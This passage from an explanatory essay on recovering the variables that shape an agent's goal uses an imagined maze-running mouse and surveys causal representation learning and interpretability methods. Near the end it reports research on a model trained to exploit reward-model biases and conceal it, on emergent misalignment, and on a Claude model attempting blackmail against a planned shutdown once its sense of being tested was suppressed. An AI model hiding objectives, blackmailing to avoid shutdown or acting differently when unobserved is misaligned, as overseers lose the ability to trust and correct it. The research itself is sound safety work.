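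More ambiguity remains here than in the linear case. The learner recovers each variable only up to relabelling and an arbitrary smooth rescaling, so a recovered temperature might be the cube of the Celsius value. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that interventional data can never remove this ambiguity. We therefore can't predict the exact result of setting a recovered variable, but a measure of how strongly each variable influences another is the same under every rescaling.

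### Tests on systems with known causes

Causal representation learning mostly works on test data that match its assumptions. For example, *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) used one intervention per hidden variable in synthetic data and obtained correlations close to one between the recovered and true variables. On images, more interventions per variable improved the result.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) object in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* that researchers mostly evaluate new methods on synthetic data built to fit those methods' assumptions. They therefore used a physical system whose hidden variables are known. Their light tunnel contains red, green and blue LEDs, two rotating polarizers that dim the light depending on the angle between them, a camera, and light sensors. The five hidden variables are the brightness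 of each colour and the angle of each polarizer. A supervised network trained on the true values reliably recovers all five from the images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

They tried three methods, and also ran each one on the output of a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. The table gives the results for two of the methods.

| Measure | Light tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
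| Contrastive method: average correlation between true and recovered variables (ideal: 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the arrows of the causal graph (ideal: 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: how well the recovered variables predict their own true variable (ideal: 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: strongest link between a recovered variable and a wrong one (ideal: 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

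The contrastive method uses single-variable interventions like those in the theorems. Its data were 10,000 images from the undisturbed tunnel and 10,000 from each of five interventions. On the real images, five runs from different random starts produced five very different causal graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise in the real images, because noise is the main difference from the simulator and the method's implementation assumes there is none.

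CITRIS tracks a system over time and requires a label for the variable the experimenter changed at each step. It also failed on the simulator, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

The third method compares several views of the same situation, such as an image and a sensor reading, and looks for the variables they share. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors. It didn't recover either angle from the images and an angle sensor, although the sensor reports the angle almost perfectly. The part of the network that processed the images had not picked up the angles.

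Failure on a system this simple is a bad sign, though success would have proved little about harder ones. The experimenters set the inputs themselves, so the experiment tests the mixing and not the assumptions about the hidden causal model. They chose methods with available code, and they can't rule out that two of the three would have worked with other network designs or more data. They also left out a step in the original CITRIS procedure that uses the true variables to choose among trained networks, which is fair because those variables aren't available in applications. After discussions with Locatello and others, they corrected the paper's account of whether different inputs always give different images, as well as a wrong statement about one of the scores. The main results stand, and they conclude that engineering is now a bottleneck alongside theory.

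*CausalVerse* (2025) reports a similar gap on realistic simulations of three physical scenes, such as a ball on a slope. When the data didn't satisfy the methods' assumptions, two methods reached average correlations of 0.58 and 0.43 with the true variables, against 0.99 for a supervised network. But a second score, for how much information about the true variables the representation contained, was 0.91 and 0.97. So the methods had captured the information, but they had mixed the variables together. (One of them aims only to recover groups of variables, so its low correlation is no surprise.)

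Variables that keep all the information in the picture are enough to define the mouse's goal, but so are the raw pixels. The modeler also wants variables that they can vary one at a time, and the low correlations cast doubt on whether the learned variables allow this.

### Whether W would come out

If the modeler ran a method of this kind on the mouse's training pictures, the method would find neither W nor C, because the cheese is always in the corner and both variables are constant. Squires and colleagues count hidden variables by the number of independent directions in which the observations vary, and a constant variable adds none. The method might recover the interior walls, since they differ from maze to maze.

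The test mazes are more promising, because both the cheese and the walls vary there. Suppose the software can move the cheese and add or remove each interior wall separately. The learned variables would then naturally be the cheese's position and one variable for each of the 40 possible interior walls. W isn't among these 41 variables, because it depends on several of them at once. As in a full-state model, the mouse's goal can be defined from the variables, but the modeler still has to find it.

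If the software had a setting that changed only whether the cheese was against a wall or in the open, causal representation learning could recover W as a separate variable. But someone who builds such a setting has usually already thought that walls might matter.

Schölkopf and colleagues make the general point that the variables one can extract, and how fine-grained they are, depend on the available interventions and other changes in the data. This also applies to the agents that seemed to find objects in the red and green grids of a picture. If the modeler's pictures only ever replace yellow objects with blue ones, full red and full green always appear and disappear together, so the data give no basis for treating them as two variables. Replacing yellow with red would provide that basis, because it removes only the green.

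The maze meets few of the theorems' conditions. W has only two values, while von Kügelgen and colleagues assume variables that can take any real value. The linear theorem requires pixels to be weighted sums of the cheese's position, which they aren't. Widening the corridors changes many walls at once, so it isn't an intervention on a single variable.

The theorems still help the modeler because they don't require anyone to name the target of an intervention. Squires and colleagues suggest applying them in biology, where small molecules might each disturb one mechanism in a cell and a researcher can apply them without knowing which. They took a similar approach to 90,000 lung cancer cells with 83 different mutations of one gene. Since nobody knows the true hidden variables in the cells, they measured accuracy on simulated data, with parameters estimated from the real cells, and recovered the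 simulated model from samples of a million or more. A modeler could similarly change the maze generator's settings one by one without understanding them. If one of the settings happened to act on the walls alone, the modeler could discover from the data a variable they had never considered. The modeler would still need to make clean, separate changes, which is demanding but less so than having the right concept.

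A recovered variable is an unnamed column of numbers, so the modeler has to compare pictures with high and low values to see what it measures. Relabelling or rescaling the variable doesn't prevent a goal from being defined in terms of it, since any function of a variable is also a function of its rescaled version.

### From learned factors to the ones a policy uses

Even a perfect representation of the maze contains variables that the mouse ignores. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) deals with a similar problem in agents that learn by copying an expert's decisions.

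Their example is a driver whose dashboard light comes on whenever the brake is applied. A network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It imitates the recorded driver well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians. The researchers reproduced this in five standard control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to what the agent could see. These agents matched the expert's recorded choices almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did.

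They also cite a simulated driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which nobody planted the misleading information. Networks given the car's past positions predicted the expert's choices better than networks without them, but when driving they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The remedy of de Haan and colleagues has three steps:

1. Learn a set of separate factors from the images, with methods of the kind that Locatello and colleagues studied.
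2. Treat each factor as either a cause of the expert's action or not. With n factors there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, or 1,024 for ten factors. Train a single network to cover all of them, by hiding a random selection of factors each time and telling the network which ones it can see.
3. Experiment to find the right graph. Either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, or run the policies and see which earn the most reward. The procedure estimates a weight for each factor from the results, so it doesn't have to try all the graphs.

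This took far fewer expert queries than DAgger, a standard method that also queries the expert. However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the demonstrations used simplified environments with a misleading variable added by hand. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state, so they need neither expert queries nor rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure never hides a factor that influences the expert. The procedure needs a representation that already separates the factors, and they tested it on two simple control systems.

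For the maze, the modeler could query the trained mouse instead of the expert, placing it in any maze and recording its choice. With the cheese's position and the 40 walls as factors, the procedure should find that the choice depends on the cheese's position and on the 24 walls that border at least one of the nine inner squares. This is correct, and it would alert a modeler who had never thought of walls. But the graph doesn't show that the mouse checks only the four sides around the cheese, or that one wall there has the same effect as three. To learn this, the modeler has to fit a function to the mouse's choices and test it in new mazes.

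The method was originally used to train a better policy, but that would fail on the mouse's training mazes, where the cheese never moves. Hiding the walls would remove the mouse's odd rule but might leave a mouse that always runs to the corner.

### Asking a language model for variables

Researchers can also ask a language model to suggest variables. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen, et al., 2024) does this for unstructured data such as text. The user chooses a target variable, the language model suggests high-level features that might be relevant to it, and a standard causal discovery algorithm infers how the measured features relate to the target. The procedure then repeats to find more variables. One version searches for the target's Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the target once their values are known.

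In the maze example, the variable to predict would be whether the mouse reached the cheese. Given pictures of successful and failed runs, a language model might suggest three features: the length of the route, the width of the corridors and whether the cheese is next to a wall (W). The modeler would measure each feature in every maze. Corridor width would partly predict whether the mouse succeeded. W would predict it fully, so adding other features would not improve the prediction.

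This procedure has an advantage over the methods backed by theorems because it doesn't need a separate intervention for every hidden variable. W only has to vary in the records, as it did in the first 1,000 test mazes. The procedure also searches for features that matter to the mouse's behaviour, instead of every feature of the maze, and the variables it suggests come with names.

But a language model's suggestions come from concepts that people have written about. It is likely to suggest walls, less likely to suggest brightness in the green grid of a shrunken image, and very unlikely to suggest whatever guided the agents that reached invisible objects. This approach also has no identifiability guarantee. The more features the model suggests, the more important it is to test the ones that are kept in new mazes.

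### Activations instead of pictures

The maze pictures contain everything the mouse might respond to. The activations of its network, the numbers its units compute for each picture, may be a better place to look for variables, because training has shaped them around what the policy uses. Suppose the cheese is in an inner square with no walls around it, and walls are added one at a time. Each new wall changes a different variable in the pictures. If the network computes whether the cheese touches a wall, the activations that represent this change when the first wall appears and stay the same for the second and third. A method applied to the activations could therefore recover W as a single variable, while the same method applied to the pictures recovers separate walls.

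Researchers have begun to apply causal representation learning to language models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) trains a network on the differences between the activations of paired inputs. The inputs in each pair differ in an unknown number of concepts, but the method assumes that each difference involves only a few. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary across the pairs, up to relabelling and rescaling. Without such assumptions, many different sets of concepts can reproduce the activations equally well, as with the rotated variables, so a network trained only to reproduce activations can't determine which set is right.

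Learning from pairs still depends on variation in the data. It recovers a concept such as sentiment if the pairs differ in sentiment. For the mouse, the pairs would have to include mazes with different walls around the cheese, although nobody would have to label the difference.

Results for large language models are harder to check than those from the light tunnel, because nobody knows the true concepts inside the models. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how concepts influence one another within a step and from earlier steps to later ones. Its method recovered the hidden structure of synthetic data, including at the scale of real language models. On real activations it found patterns that people could interpret, but the language model may not use them.

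Another difficulty is that most causal representation learning assumes fewer hidden variables than observed quantities, such as a few causes behind thousands of pixels. A language model may represent far more concepts than a layer has units, and *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists this case as an important area for future research. A maze agent's small network might not have this problem, but no one has proved that it doesn't.

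*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defends the theorems on practical grounds. A guarantee specifies what supports a claim, whatever the model's size, so it can reduce the number of experiments researchers need. The paper also considers whether the assumptions still hold in deployment and whether the remaining ambiguity is small enough for the task. For the mouse, the first question is harder. A method may recover a variable from test mazes with thin black walls, but the network may respond differently to hedges in deployment.

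The network may also compute a recovered variable without using it. The mouse's network could represent that the cheese touches a wall and still choose the route using another feature that happens to appear with walls in every picture. To find out, the modeler has to change the activations directly and see whether the mouse goes somewhere else.

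## Reading the variables out of the network: interpretability

If the mouse's choice depends on whether the cheese touches a wall, its network must carry that information somewhere. Interpretability researchers look for such information inside networks, though in most published successes they started with a good guess about what to look for.

### What would count as finding the goal's variable

Suppose the modeler notices a group of units that are active whenever the cheese touches a wall. Three kinds of evidence together would make a good case that these units carry the variable in the mouse's goal:

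- Tracking: their activity changes when someone adds a wall beside the cheese and stays the same when someone adds one elsewhere.
- Redirection: overwriting their activity changes where the mouse goes, and the mouse still takes a direct route. If it wanders or gets stuck, the change may simply have damaged the network.
- Generalization: both results hold in kinds of maze that the modeler didn't use to find the units.

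Tracking alone is weak evidence, because the network may represent a variable without using it. Researchers often test for tracking with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable, chosen beforehand, from the network's activations.

Redirection needs a control, since any large enough change to a network's activations will change its behaviour. The modeler should compare the effect of redirection with the effect of random changes of the same size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires this control because a network may store several features in overlapping form, so that changing one disturbs the rest.

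### Swapping activations between two mazes

Causal abstraction, introduced earlier as a test of whether a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one, also applies to networks. The detailed model is the network, with every unit as a variable, and the simple model is an algorithm the network may be carrying out. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose this as a theoretical foundation for interpretability and describe many of its methods in these terms.

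For the mouse, the algorithm could be "find the cheese's square, check whether it touches a wall, then head for the cheese if it does and for the corner if it doesn't". The modeler suspects that certain units hold the result of the wall check, W, and tests this by swapping activations:

1. Choose two mazes. In maze A, the cheese is in the open on square a, so the mouse goes to the corner. In maze B, the cheese touches a wall on square b, so the mouse goes to b.
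2. Run the network on the picture of maze B and record the activations of the suspected units.
3. Run the network on the picture of maze A, but overwrite those units with the values from maze B. The later layers then use the new values.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The cheese's square is still a, but W is now 1, so the algorithm heads for a.
5. Check whether the mouse does the same, and repeat with many pairs of mazes. The share of pairs in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

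The mouse would now walk to cheese in the open, which it never does by itself. Other results would point to other explanations.

| What the swapped units hold | Where the mouse goes in maze A |
|---|---|
| Whether the cheese touches a wall | Square a, where the cheese is |
| The square the mouse has chosen to head for | Square b, which is empty in maze A |
| The cheese's position, while other units check for walls | The corner |
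| Nothing that the mouse uses | The corner |

To separate the last two rows, the modeler can use a maze A in which the cheese does touch a wall. If the units hold the cheese's position, the mouse will head for b, and if the mouse doesn't use the units, it will go to the cheese as usual.

If the test mazes are too similar, the wrong units can appear to hold W. Suppose the units record only whether there is a wall to the left of the cheese, and a later layer combines this with the other three sides. There are 14 patterns with at least one wall and at least one open side, and 7 of them have a wall on the left. If the cheese in maze A has no walls next to it and maze B is equally likely to have any of the 14 patterns, the network and the algorithm will agree in half of the pairs. But if every maze B has a wall to the left of the cheese, they will agree in all of them, and the modeler will think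 that the units hold W.

A network may spread a variable over several units. Suppose one unit holds p + w and another holds p − w, where p is the cheese's brightness and w is 1 if the cheese touches a wall and 0 otherwise. Maze A has p = 3 and w = 0, so both units hold 3. Maze B has p = 1 and w = 1, so they hold 2 and 0. Copying only the first unit from B into A gives 2 and 3, which corresponds to w = −0.5, a value that no maze produces. To change only w, the modeler has to convert the two units into p and w, replace w, and convert back, which gives 4 and 2.

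A method called distributed alignment search automates this. It looks for a rotation of the activations after which some of the new coordinates behave like the algorithm's variables. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's as closely as possible. Large networks rarely match exactly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability work on them as aiming for an approximate causal abstraction. Somebody has to write down an algorithm that contains W before the search can start, so the method can confirm and locate W only after someone has proposed it.

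### If the map can be anything, every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible function and prove that one can then match any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for pictures with finitely many pixel values.
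2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from them which maze the network was given and what values the algorithm's variables would have there. After a swap, the map can select whatever activations produce the output that the algorithm would give. The map can therefore make the network appear to implement the algorithm even if the network is computing something else entirely.

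For example, let E be 1 if the maze has an even number of wall segments and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if E equals W and 0 otherwise. Suppose an algorithm computes E and M from the picture, then sends the mouse to the cheese if E = M and to the corner otherwise. This algorithm always agrees with the mouse's rule, because E = M exactly when W = 1. In it, swapping E between a maze with an even count and one with an odd count reverses the mouse's choice. The mouse's network may never count walls, but with an unrestricted map the modeler could "find" E in it with perfect accuracy.

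Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two comparisons between lists of numbers had the same result. With the most flexible map, interchange accuracy was over 80% even for a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first list of numbers, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map. The researchers attribute this to the map having too little capacity. In another task, language models of several sizes had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible maps could match the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, and matched it perfectly to models with random weights.

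The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, for which this result doesn't hold. In the largest language model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own skill during training, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store features linearly, and there is evidence that they store some in other ways. Sutter and colleagues find the linear view appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may be learning part of the task.

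Testing whether the map generalizes is a better reply for the modeler's purposes. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names, it did badly on sentences with other names. The modeler can likewise fit the map on some mazes and test it on mazes with different layouts and colours. This test is only a partial defence, because the flexible maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. The modeler can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the mouse's network. If W is just as easy to find there, the modeler has learned nothing about the mouse from finding it.

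The objection has little force if the researcher fits no map and just copies the raw activations of units chosen in advance.

### The maze network that prefers nearby cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The study is old for this field, but it examined a real agent similar to the invented mouse.

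In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places part at some square, the "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. From three distances, they could predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy:

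- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The straight-line distance from the decision square still mattered after controlling for walking distance, so the agent was drawn to cheese that looked close in the picture.

This is the same kind of switch as W. The decision square depends on the walls, so a modeler who recorded only C, D, X and U would see a mixture of two goals. The researchers found the switch from behaviour, by testing 11 measurements they had chosen themselves, and almost 18% of the outcomes remained unpredicted.

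They then examined a layer of the network with 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 × 16. By eye, they found 11 grids in which the active spot followed the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these grids with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Two positions of the cheese often lead to the same move, so the 40% isn't a success rate. The 11% shows that the grids also weakly carry information about something other than the cheese's position.

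Raising a single activation in one grid often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to a chosen square. Over all squares, this came to 0.647 when they changed one grid and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have tracked the cheese in other ways they hadn't found.

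They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar "top-right vector" had an effect when added but not when subtracted. A clean variable for how much the agent values the cheese should work in both directions. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that it acts on what the agent perceives rather than what it prefers.

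So the researchers found C in the network, but anyone would have put that variable in the model. They didn't find the distance switch. When they swapped in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored that position, as it often ignores real cheese that far away, so the switch presumably depends on these grids.

### Sparse autoencoders: features that nobody asked for

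A modeler who doesn't know what to look for needs a method that proposes features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this by rewriting another network's activations as a sum of a few standard directions. If x is the list of activations for one input, the autoencoder computes a longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for having many nonzero f values at once. Researchers guess what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that make its f large. The method is popular because its features tend to be easier to interpret than single units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

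The penalty affects which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose a layer of the mouse's network records the four sides of the cheese's square separately. One possible dictionary (the set of directions) has a feature for each side. Over the 14 patterns with at least one wall and one open side, an average of two features are active. A larger dictionary could have a feature for each pattern, with only one active at a time. The penalty favors the larger dictionary, although the extra features add no information. Neither dictionary contains W. An autoencoder would probably find W as a single feature only in a layer where the network has already combined the four sides.

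Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six features, while a large one may have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". To test whether this happens in real networks, they compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there.

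"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes an autoencoder trained on the directions found by another autoencoder. The second autoencoder split a feature for "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper concludes that a small dictionary of features is incomplete and that a large one contains features that can be divided further. It recommends trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

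Even when an autoencoder's size is fixed, the features it learns depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions).

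| Language model | Features per autoencoder | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that when nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that make sense to people. Smaller autoencoders and an older type were more consistent between runs. The paper concludes that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of what the network "truly" uses.

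If one run fails to produce a feature for walls, then, the modeler can't conclude that the mouse ignores walls.

A feature may also be inactive in some cases that it seems to cover. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work on feature absorption, in which an autoencoder has a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", and a specific one, such as the word "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion" because the specific one already covers it. In the maze, a feature for "the cheese touches a wall" might be inactive whenever the cheese is in a dead end, because a separate feature covers dead ends. A modeler who trusted the first feature would expect the mouse to ignore cheese in dead ends. Running the mouse in a few such mazes would show that the exception comes from the autoencoder, not the mouse's goal.

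### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Sparse autoencoders have had some success with a surprising failure called emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI connect this to features for "misaligned personas". Strengthening these features made a model more misaligned, and weakening them made it less so. A "toxic persona" feature had an especially strong effect and also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers showed any problem.

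Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared the features of four models with public weights before and after the narrow training. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction returned misaligned models close to their original rates. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

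This comes closer than the maze study to finding a variable the modeler had left out. A causal model of training on insecure code would naturally include variables for the request, the code and its flaws, but not for "talks like a villain". Comparing features can reveal such a variable without anyone naming it first. It helped that people have a word for villains and that the training data contain many of them.

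A feature found in an already misaligned model might reflect what changed without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

However, these results are better evidence of tendencies than of goals, because the rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether a model pursues an outcome by new means. The narrow training also rewarded bad answers, so this isn't goal misgeneralization.

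### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people can discover a model's goal without being told what it is. They trained a language model to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as favouring answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

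The teams found a variable they hadn't been given, but they used several techniques, including searching the training data, so we can't credit interpretability alone. The designers had also planted a goal that fits in one English sentence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model and its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others can test their methods on it.

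*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduces the "Jacobian lens", a newer method that gives its results as words. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations shifts the network's final activations, at the same point in the text or later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. They combine the average with the model's own table for turning final activations into words, which gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary. On average, pushing the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. To read an activation, the lens ranks the words by how strongly the activation points in their directions.

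Swaps made with this method come close to the test for W. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing its direction with that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. An intervention that correctly changes four different answers probably acts on something the model uses as a variable.

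In the hidden-objective model, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words just before the model answered, even for ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, and an older lens applied to the hidden-objective model showed neither. This is a strong result for detection, but the researchers already knew the objective and searched for two words that describe it. Most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice the two odd ones and then work out which biases they referred to.

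A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more relevant to missing variables. The model played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As the model read the emails, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this kind.

| | Before removal | After removal |
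|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

A causal model of this scenario would have variables for the affair, the shutdown and the emails. It would omit whether the AI thinks the scene is staged, which affects what the AI does, much as the attackers' beliefs about the scorer affected their behavior in the Hugging Face incident. The effect is modest, since the AI declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs. Evaluators had long worried that models might recognize tests, so the lens confirmed and measured a variable they already had in mind.

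A lens like this can miss a goal for at least two reasons. First, a network may hold the same information in more than one form. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If a goal works through a well-practised routine like this, changing the variable that the lens shows may not redirect the behaviour, and the lens may not show the goal at all. Second, the lens can only use single entries in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. At some points in a text, nobody can make sense of the lens's top words.

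### Concepts without a name

The mouse's network has no vocabulary, so a lens can't put its features into words. The modeler would have to name them, which is easy for "the cheese touches a wall" and hard for whatever guided the agents that reached invisible objects. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machines' concepts because existing words don't fit them. A modeler who uses the nearest familiar word instead is assuming that it covers the same cases as the machine's concept.

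A new word is only useful if people can apply it to new cases. Schut and colleagues taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, so people can learn a machine's concept from examples even when nobody has a short definition of it. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the grandmasters already knew the game extremely well and a better move is a clear sign of understanding.

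A set of examples can fit more than one concept. Suppose the modeler learns the mouse's feature from pictures that show 10 of the 15 possible patterns of walls around the cheese, each marked "active" or "inactive". Each of the five remaining patterns could be active or inactive, so 2⁵ = 32 different concepts fit everything the modeler has seen. A person will probably pick a simple one, which may be wrong.

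Paulo and Belrose automatically generated explanations for the features of their autoencoders and scored each explanation by how well it separated 100 texts on which the feature was active from 100 on which it wasn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62. Some scored above 0.9, such as the one for a feature that responds to adverbs of frequency like "often". So a typical label only roughly describes its feature, and a modeler who uses the label as a variable in a causal model also brings in its errors.

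### From a feature in the network to a property of the maze

A feature depends on the picture of the maze, while the modeler's causal model describes the maze itself. Every wall in training was black, so "a wall beside the cheese" and "black pixels beside the cheese" always occurred together. Naming the feature after walls is therefore a guess that it responds to walls rather than black pixels, and two unusual mazes can test that guess.

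| Test maze | A feature that follows walls, however drawn | A feature that follows black pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Black wall beside the cheese | Active | Active |
| Green hedge beside the cheese, which blocks the way | Active | Inactive |
| Black paint on the floor beside the cheese, no wall | Inactive | Active |

If the feature follows black pixels, the modeler should add a variable for black pixels beside the cheese. W works equally well as long as all walls are black, but fails once deployment includes hedges. Swapping activations wouldn't reveal this, because it shows that the feature controls the mouse's choice but not what activates the feature in untried mazes.

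This step was unusually easy in the study by Mini and colleagues because each 16 × 16 grid of activations kept the layout of the picture. They could convert a position in the grid into a position in the 25 × 25 maze by simple scaling. Most features in language models have no such layout. Tracing persona features to web documents, as Vetter and colleagues did, shows what kind of text the features come from, but not which situations will activate them in use.

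Once the modeler has a property of the maze, they can measure it without the network and add it to the causal model with an arrow into D, as with W.

A feature can be useful even if nobody can translate it. The modeler can treat it as a variable, measure it by running the first layers of the network on a picture, and set it by overwriting the activations. To predict the effect of wider corridors, they could draw 1,000 mazes with wider corridors and count how often the feature is active. But once they have the mazes, they could just as well run the whole network and see where the mouse goes. A description in terms of walls lets them make the prediction from the plans for the maze generator, before any mazes are drawn.
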